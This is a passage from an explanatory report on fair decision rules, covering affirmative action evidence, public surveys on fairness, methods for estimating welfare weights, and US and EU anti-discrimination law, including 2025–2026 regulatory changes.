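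*Shifting Pathways* (Mello, Melo and Santos, 2026) followed whole cohorts from the start of high school and compared towns where the quota grew a lot with towns where it grew less. Public-school students became 2.7% more likely to finish high school and 5.1% more likely to take the entrance exam. Some of these students benefited from the prospect of a place whether or not they got one, and the weighted rule leaves out this benefit. Mello and colleagues found no increase in the share of public-school students who completed college on time, although federal degrees often take longer than the study's eight-year window allows.

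Private-school students' enrolment at federal universities fell by 7.3%, while their enrolment at private colleges rose by 5.8% and their on-time graduation by 4%. The study has no data on their later earnings, so it is unclear whether finishing sooner at a less selective college was a gain.

### The mismatch hypothesis

Critics of affirmative action argue that students admitted with weaker records struggle among better-prepared classmates and would do better at a less selective university. Economists call this the mismatch hypothesis. If it is true, these applicants have negative welfare scores, and the university harms the people it is trying to help by admitting them.

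The main evidence for mismatch also comes from California's ban on affirmative action. Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues (2014), in *Affirmative action and university fit*, found that graduation rates among minority students rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. Some campuses were better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less-prepared ones, and the ban led to a better match between students and campuses. By their preferred estimate, the better match explains 18% of the increase, or about 0.8 points, so mismatch was a small part of the change even on the critics' own evidence.

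Bleemer disputes that part too. The data behind the 2014 study recorded test scores and grades only roughly, and the effect disappears when Bleemer uses exact values. The 2014 study also uses graduation rates within the University of California, which leave out students whom the ban sent elsewhere, while Bleemer's figures include every applicant, wherever they enrolled.

Richard Sander, a prominent supporter of the mismatch hypothesis, objects that minority enrolment at the university was higher within a couple of years of the ban. In The College Fix's *UC study claims affirmative action ban hurt minorities but won't release data*, he adds that the number of minority students earning science degrees there roughly tripled between 2000–02 and 2014. These totals matter for the university's diversity, but much else changed over those years, so they don't show what would have happened to the same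 applicants without the ban. Bleemer tries to estimate this by comparing them with similar white and Asian applicants.

The argument is stronger for science and engineering. Black and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz in which marginal students at the more selective Californian campuses were less likely to graduate in these subjects. Students in California's top 4% policy were also somewhat less likely to. In Texas the estimated fall in this likelihood was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

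Bleemer tested the mismatch explanation directly with course records from five campuses. After the ban, minority students' test scores were closer to those of their classmates in introductory science courses. If mismatch had been holding them back, their grades should have improved, and more should have gone on to the next course. Neither happened, and the plausible range for the change in the share who continued was only −2.3 to +3.5 percentage points. Their earlier schooling explained the gap between them and other students.

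Brazil's large quota provides a further test of mismatch. In the most selective tenth of federal programmes, the share of entrants from public schools rose from 33% in 2012 to 51% in 2016, and four-year dropout rates did not increase. The Texan and Californian percentage plans are weaker evidence on mismatch because they chose students with top grades. Affirmative action in California also admitted people with weaker grades, and when it ended, the number of degrees earned fell most among applicants with the weakest records.

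### Predictors with and without race

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, predicted the college grades of Black and white American students from their high school records, once with race as an input and once without. For any given share of Black students in the admitted class, the model that used race selected a class that went on to earn better grades.

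The model without race does worse because the same facts can predict college grades differently in different groups. Suppose test scores are the best guide to college grades among white students, while school grades are the best guide among Black students, who have had less coaching for the tests. A model that ignores race learns mostly from the larger group. When it compares two Black applicants, it ranks the one with the better test score higher, though that applicant is often the weaker student. A university that used it to admit more Black students would then pass over stronger Black applicants for weaker ones. The comparison of the models covered only people who had gone to college, and it measured their grades, not how much each person gained from a place.

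In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) found that removing race from a model that ranks applications to a selective American university made the top-ranked group less diverse and hardly improved its academic records. The ranking also depended heavily on chance. When the researchers retrained a model on resampled data, at most 9% of applicants were in the top fifth every time. With so many applicants nearly tied, a university can exchange some of them with little academic loss, as the theory of the first swaps predicts.

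Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues found that test scores predicted academic results at highly selective colleges about four times as strongly as high school grades did, according to The College Fix's *New research backs standardized tests as predictor of 'college success—without bias'*. A highly selective college that admitted people by class rank alone would therefore lose useful information. Yet California's top 4% students had low scores and earned better college grades than expected. Both results can hold because a score that predicts well for applicants in general can still underrate those from poor schools.

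### What the exchange costs the university

The university's loss depends on what it counts as a good result. If it counts graduates, the Texas rule made UT Austin better off. California's top 4% students had a graduation rate 2 percentage points below the campus average. But the loss should be measured against the students they displaced, who were also weaker than average, so it may be smaller than 2 points, or zero. In Brazil, stable dropout rates suggest that the federal universities lost few graduates.

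A university that counts entry scores, which affect its reputation, loses by reserving places. Brazilian students who entered through reserved places averaged 632 points on the entrance exam, compared with 677 for those in open places. City Journal, a magazine critical of Texas's guaranteed-admission plan, reports that students admitted under it at first earned higher first-year grades than their classmates, but that the gap had almost closed by 2008. Even if the grades were equal, the university would lose nothing by that measure.

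These studies leave out most of the financial costs to the university. UT Austin opened outreach centres, visited new high schools and redirected scholarships to them. A university that relies on fees and donations would also lose income if it replaced richer students with poorer ones. This matters less at a Brazilian federal university that charges no tuition. A private university could therefore face a higher cost than these public ones, even if its new students graduated just as often.

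## Surveys and law: how much weight the receiver's interests are given

The admissions studies estimate what a university place is worth to the people who gain or lose it, but these estimates can't establish how many graduates, or how much reputation, a university should give up to reassign a place. Similarly, the weighted rule in the loan example needs a welfare weight, and no theory supplies one. An institution could take the weight from public opinion or infer it from past decisions, but the law limits how it may use that weight.

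### Favouring disadvantaged groups

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,193 US residents. Of the participants, 598 read about software that recommends job applicants for interviews, and 595 about software that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some read that the software favoured members of historically marginalised groups over similar people from other groups (an "affirmative" algorithm). Others read that it favoured historically privileged groups, or that it treated everybody alike regardless of group. A control group read nothing about how the software treated different groups. Participants then rated the software's fairness and their trust in it from 0 to 6, and its objectivity and their support for it from −3 to 3.

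For both hiring and bail, participants preferred the software that ignored group membership. For hiring, they rated the affirmative software lower, but still above software that favoured privileged groups. For bail, they rated those two versions about equally badly.

These ratings varied with participants' politics and race. In hiring, liberals rated the affirmative software as highly as the neutral one, while conservatives considered it as unfair as software that favoured the privileged. In the bail study, the clearest division was between white participants, who disliked the affirmative version, and everyone else, who rated it about as highly as the neutral one. Lima and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. About 82% of participants named racial minorities as marginalised, but conservatives were less likely to do so than liberals,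 and in the bail study white participants were less likely to do so than others. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination, which made no measurable difference to their ratings.

The study provides little evidence about the size of the welfare weight, because the affirmative software chose between people with similar qualifications or criminal records. An employer gives up almost nothing by choosing one of two equally good candidates. Participants therefore judged whether any preference is acceptable, not how much lost output it would justify.

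### Judging a rule by one's own result

Applicants' answers to survey questions depend heavily on how the decision went for them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They described a new algorithm that awarded a "Master" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. Half the participants saw a table showing error rates of around 6% for every group. The others saw a table showing error rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with similar gaps by age and race.

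The researchers then told each participant that they had passed or failed, and explained at the end that the result was random. People who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.04 points lower on a 7-point scale than people who passed. People who saw the unequal error rates rated it only 0.41 points lower than those who saw equal ones. Failing lowered the rating even among participants who had expected to fail. Three other factors together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings: who had built the algorithm, how much the organisation published about it and whether staff reviewed its decisions.

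If a lender surveyed applicants after its decisions, their fairness ratings would therefore mostly reflect whether they had been accepted. With an effect of this size, raising the acceptance rate from 20% to 30% would raise the average rating by about 0.1 points, whether or not the extra loans helped the borrowers. Surveying people before they know their result avoids this problem, much as the veil of ignorance does in theory.

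### Trading total benefit against equal shares

A survey is more useful if it shows respondents the trade-off behind a preference. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) does this with a real example. GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps, finds many of its users through Google advertisements. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but under the default advertising settings only about 7% of applicants were Spanish speakers. Advertisements in Spanish cost 1.4 to 3.8 times as much per applicant, depending on the bidding method.

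The researchers measured how many applicants a day GetCalFresh would bring in if it spent the same budget entirely on English advertisements or entirely on Spanish ones. They assumed that the results for any mixture would fall on a straight line between the two. The third row below applies their calculation to the mixture that matches the Spanish-speaking share of the poor population.

| Budget spent on Spanish advertisements | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
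|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Koenecke and colleagues then showed 1,532 American Democrats and Republicans pairs of options like these and asked which they preferred. Each respondent saw one of five versions of the trade-off, two of them based on real costs. After adjusting the sample to match the US population, they estimate that in the version shown in the table, about 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the option with the highest total to all the others. The figures were almost the same when Spanish-speaking applicants were cheaper to reach. In every group they examined, whether by age, sex, race, income, education, religion or party, most people would give up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers.

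In the table, each additional Spanish-speaking applicant means about 2.9 fewer English-speaking ones. Someone who applied one fixed weight would spend the whole budget on Spanish advertisements if they valued a Spanish speaker at more than 2.9 English speakers, and on English ones if less. Many respondents chose a mixture instead, so they seem to care about each group's share of applicants as well as about who benefits. The weighted rule can't express a preference about shares because it adds up fixed values person by person.

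Answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether to help one Spanish speaker or several English speakers (three or six, depending on the version), most people in both parties chose the English speakers. Far fewer of the same respondents supported affirmative action at work (12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats) or thought race should be a major factor in college admissions (2% and 16%). A lender could therefore get quite different welfare weights from the same people depending on whether it asked about single applicants, whole populations or a policy with a familiar name.

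GetCalFresh acted on the findings and shifted its advertising budget so that Spanish speakers would make up roughly their share of the poor population.

### From stated preferences to a decision rule

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for turning people's preferences about shares into decisions. Its example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that could pay for some clients' rides to court. A client who misses a court date may go to jail, and some miss theirs because they have no transport.

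The obvious policy is to give rides to court to the people whose attendance would improve most per dollar. Rides cost less for people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records of 22,283 cases and assumed a cost of $5 per mile. They calculate that with a budget of $80,000, this policy would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

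Their method has policymakers state how much they dislike such gaps, then finds the policy with the highest value of

average value of the decisions and their results − the sum over groups of λ × |average spending on the group − average spending on everybody|,

without exceeding the budget. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever way it goes. The first part can include more than attendance. In one version, a ride has some value even if the client would have come anyway, and both rides and attendance count for more for people who often encounter the police, because they are more likely to go to jail over a missed date. To find λ, the researchers suggest showing policymakers a series of choices and picking the value that fits their answers best. The best policy is then the solution to a linear program, a standard type of problem that ordinary software solves in a second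 or two for a thousand types of client.

The method also works for the earlier lending example with two groups of 800 applicants, where the lender's profit was 12,500 and the gap in acceptance rates was 12.5 percentage points. If the lender's directors would give up 100 of profit for each point the gap narrows, the best thresholds are 0.775 for group A and 0.825 for group B. These thresholds halve the gap and cost the lender 312.50, a quarter of the cost of closing it completely. If the directors would give up 200 or more per point, closing the gap completely is best.

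The penalty, like parity, doesn't count borrowers' gains. A designer would have to add those gains to the first part of the formula, which again requires estimating the treatment effect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose learning the effects from a trial. They calculate that adding a preference about shares doesn't increase the amount of trial data needed, because the designer can work out each group's share exactly from the policy.

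The researchers also polled 136 Americans, a sample that matched the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents considered an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived further from the courthouse. Most would accept more missed court dates to give Black clients more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave Black clients about half of the rides, though answers varied widely within each party. A poll this small can show that people disagree, but its average is too uncertain to set λ for a real programme.

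### Inferring the weight from past decisions

An institution's past choices also imply a welfare weight, as when a lender with a threshold of 0.70 acts as though α were 0.25. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) presents a method for estimating such weights from data. A programme may rank a group first because its members benefit more or because the programme gives their benefits more weight. The ranking alone doesn't show which reason applies, but a randomised trial shows who benefits.

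They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families who sent their children to school and took them to the doctor. The government ranked households by a poverty score. It also introduced the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages about two years before 186 others, so the researchers could estimate how much each kind of household gained. They then looked for the weights that best explained the ranking, on the assumption that the value of paying a household is

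household's weight × (gain in consumption + value of health × gain in health + value of schooling × gain in schooling + a constant).

The constant stands for whatever value the programme has apart from these measured gains.

The government's ranking gave Indigenous households about 47% higher priority for payments than otherwise similar households, but this doesn't show that it valued their gains more. The payments also raised their consumption more, by enough that the ranking is consistent with counting their gains about 12% less than other households' gains. If the government had counted everyone's gains equally, it would have ranked Indigenous households even higher.

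In 2021 the researchers asked 315 Mexican residents how they would distribute such payments. The residents' weights were mostly similar to those implied by the ranking, and both gave more weight to poorer households. But residents valued one fewer sick day for a young child at about a third of a day's consumption, while the ranking implied a value of at most 2%. Both estimates are imprecise, but a government could use this kind of comparison to find out whether its formula neglects something its citizens care about.

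The method would be harder to apply to a lender because it requires a trial that covers every kind of applicant, including those the lender would never accept. The South African trial left those applicants out. The method also treats mistaken beliefs as values. A bank with a threshold of 0.70 might care about its borrowers, or it might overestimate their chance of repaying. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken beliefs can distort the weights, and suggest that a policymaker who is surprised by the weights should change the policy. Their estimates also depend on which characteristics the analyst includes. If officials favour one race and the analyst leaves race out, the estimates may show a preference for whatever income level is common in that race.

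### What stated preferences cannot settle

None of these surveys asked how much profit a lender or employer should give up to benefit the people it decides about, which is the question it faces most directly. Koenecke's respondents divided a charity's budget among people who all needed help, and Chohlas-Wood's divided a public budget. The respondents gave up other people's enrolments and court dates, but nothing of their own. Shareholders, borrowers with good credit and borrowers with bad credit would probably disagree about how much profit a bank should give up.

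Someone still has to decide whose answers count. Koenecke and colleagues lacked the resources to translate their survey into Spanish or to seek out people who receive food stamps, though they consider the views of both groups especially important. Letting only the affected people decide raises another problem, because they gain from a high weight on their interests and bear little of the resulting loss.

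An average can also hide a disagreement that no choice of weight can resolve. If half of the public wants a lender to ignore group membership and the other half wants it to favour disadvantaged groups, a rule that slightly favours those groups satisfies neither half. Legislators and courts handle such conflicts by deciding which considerations an institution may use.

Surveys can't replace evidence about how decisions affect people. A respondent can say that a poor borrower's gain should count double, but can't tell whether a loan would benefit that borrower. In Egypt, even experienced loan officers misjudged which business owners a bigger loan would help.

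### Disparate impact in US law

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating somebody differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, such as refusing to hire women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that excludes one group more often, without sufficient justification. Requiring office staff to be 180 cm tall is disparate impact, even if the employer did not intend to exclude women.

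The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). It later accepted them for age discrimination at work and, in 2015, for housing. Congress wrote the employment version into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which sets out three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a test, excludes a protected group disproportionately.
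2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that has less impact and serves the employer's needs, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

The job test at the US retail chain would probably have survived such a claim, because it did not reduce minority hiring.

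The third step is the most relevant here because it can require a decision maker to change a rule that works well for it. But it does not let a lender or employer set separate thresholds by race or sex, since that would usually be disparate treatment. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that US law forbids optimising for equal shares across protected groups in some contexts. Lima and colleagues think their affirmative algorithm would probably be illegal in the United States after the Supreme Court's decision on university admissions, but might be defensible in the EU, where the law takes more account of past disadvantage.

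### How much an alternative may cost

The statute doesn't specify how much accuracy or profit an employer must sacrifice. In 1988 four Supreme Court justices wrote that the cost of an alternative matters in judging whether it would serve the employer as well as the existing practice. The 1991 law refers courts back to the case law of 1989, which left the point unsettled. For lenders, the official commentary on the credit rules used to allow a practice that met a legitimate business need, unless the lender could reasonably meet that need as well by means with a smaller impact. The words "as well" suggest that a lender had to accept an equally good alternative and perhaps a slightly worse one, but not one that caused a large loss.

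The two-group lending example shows how little that may achieve.

| Change to the lender's rule | Profit given up | Group A's acceptance rate as a share of group B's |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.80 for everybody) | 0% | 50% |
| 0.79 for everybody | 0.4% | 52% |
| 0.75 for everybody | 10% | 60% |
| 0.75 for group A, 0.85 for group B | 10% | 100% |

A court might regard the option in the second row as an equally good alternative, but it barely changes the ratio. The option in the third row would help both groups, but a lender could reasonably object to losing a tenth of its profit. The option in the last row uses group membership. Federal guidelines issued for employers in 1978 took a ratio below 80% as a sign of disparate impact. To reach 80% with one threshold for everybody, this lender would have to lower the threshold to 0.5 and would make an overall loss.

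A less discriminatory alternative is therefore most likely to come from a different score. Two models can be about equally accurate and still rank people near the threshold differently, so switching models may let the decision maker accept more people from the disadvantaged group at no loss. Rodolfa and colleagues found adjustments that caused little loss, but these relied on separate thresholds, so they don't show how common such models are. It is unclear whether a court would expect a lender to accept a loss like the 4.9% of profit that Kozodoi and colleagues estimated for partially reducing the gap.

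### What federal agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The most detailed result for lending is a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, states that the act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

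The CFPB argues that the Supreme Court examines each statute separately, and that the credit act lacks the wording about effects that the Court has relied on in other laws. The earlier regulation relied on the act's legislative history. A 1976 Senate report had said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a lender can be liable under the credit act for the effects of its practices alone.

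The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which matters more for the welfare weight. Under the old regulation, a commercial lender could set up a programme for people who would probably not get credit on its usual terms, and could require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex. The lender needed a written plan that identified the group the programme would benefit. This let lenders legally give one group's gains a higher weight and accept a lower threshold for it. The CFPB describes its changes as new prohibitions and conditions. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that commercial lenders can practically no longer offer these programmes. Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022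 guidance that had encouraged such programmes.

The third change narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. A statement must now show an intention to discriminate, and leaving consumers with a bad impression is no longer enough. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the old provision had stopped lenders from choosing not to open branches or advertise in Black neighbourhoods. None of the formulas in this literature include people who never apply, so neither a fairness rule nor a welfare weight would reveal their loss.

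Other agencies moved in the same direction. In July 2026 the Education Department withdrew its disparate-impact rule, so it will treat a school policy that harms one group more than others as discrimination only if the harm is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

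Agencies can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims over jobs and housing. Whether they can still do so for credit depends on the courts. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over all three changes, and NCLC describes a separate case in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn the rule. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, employment and education (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

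So a nationwide lender still has reasons to look for less discriminatory scores, but a federal regulator is much less likely to ask whether it did.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. It classes software as high-risk if the software assesses individuals' creditworthiness, filters or evaluates job applicants, or decides on admission to schools and universities. Software that only detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category.

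A company that develops a high-risk system must manage the risks it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the act does not define that level or specify how much accuracy a developer may give up for fairness.

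Institutions that use such a system must also assign competent staff to oversee it and tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them. Public bodies, and lenders that use it for credit scoring, must first assess its impact on fundamental rights, including who might be harmed and what the institution would do about it. People significantly affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. Regulators get access to documentation and data, and roughly this kind of access makes discrimination detectable in the model by Rambachan and colleagues.

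As adopted, the act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for credit, hiring and education, so when institutions must comply depends on that amendment. Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including a ban on most software that infers people's emotions at work or in education.

### Discrimination and welfare are different tests

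American and European discrimination rules compare groups or look at how an institution reached its decision. They do not require the institution to maximise the welfare of the people it decides about. A lender that refuses everybody with a repayment chance of 0.79 breaks no discrimination law if these applicants are spread evenly across races and sexes, even though the loans would cost it very little and help the borrowers a lot. A lender that makes harmful loans also breaks no discrimination law if it harms every group equally.

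Some laws protect borrowers from harm more directly. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states have to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. This duty could stop a lender from making loans that leave borrowers worse off on average, but it does not entitle people to loans that would benefit them if the lender prefers not to make them.
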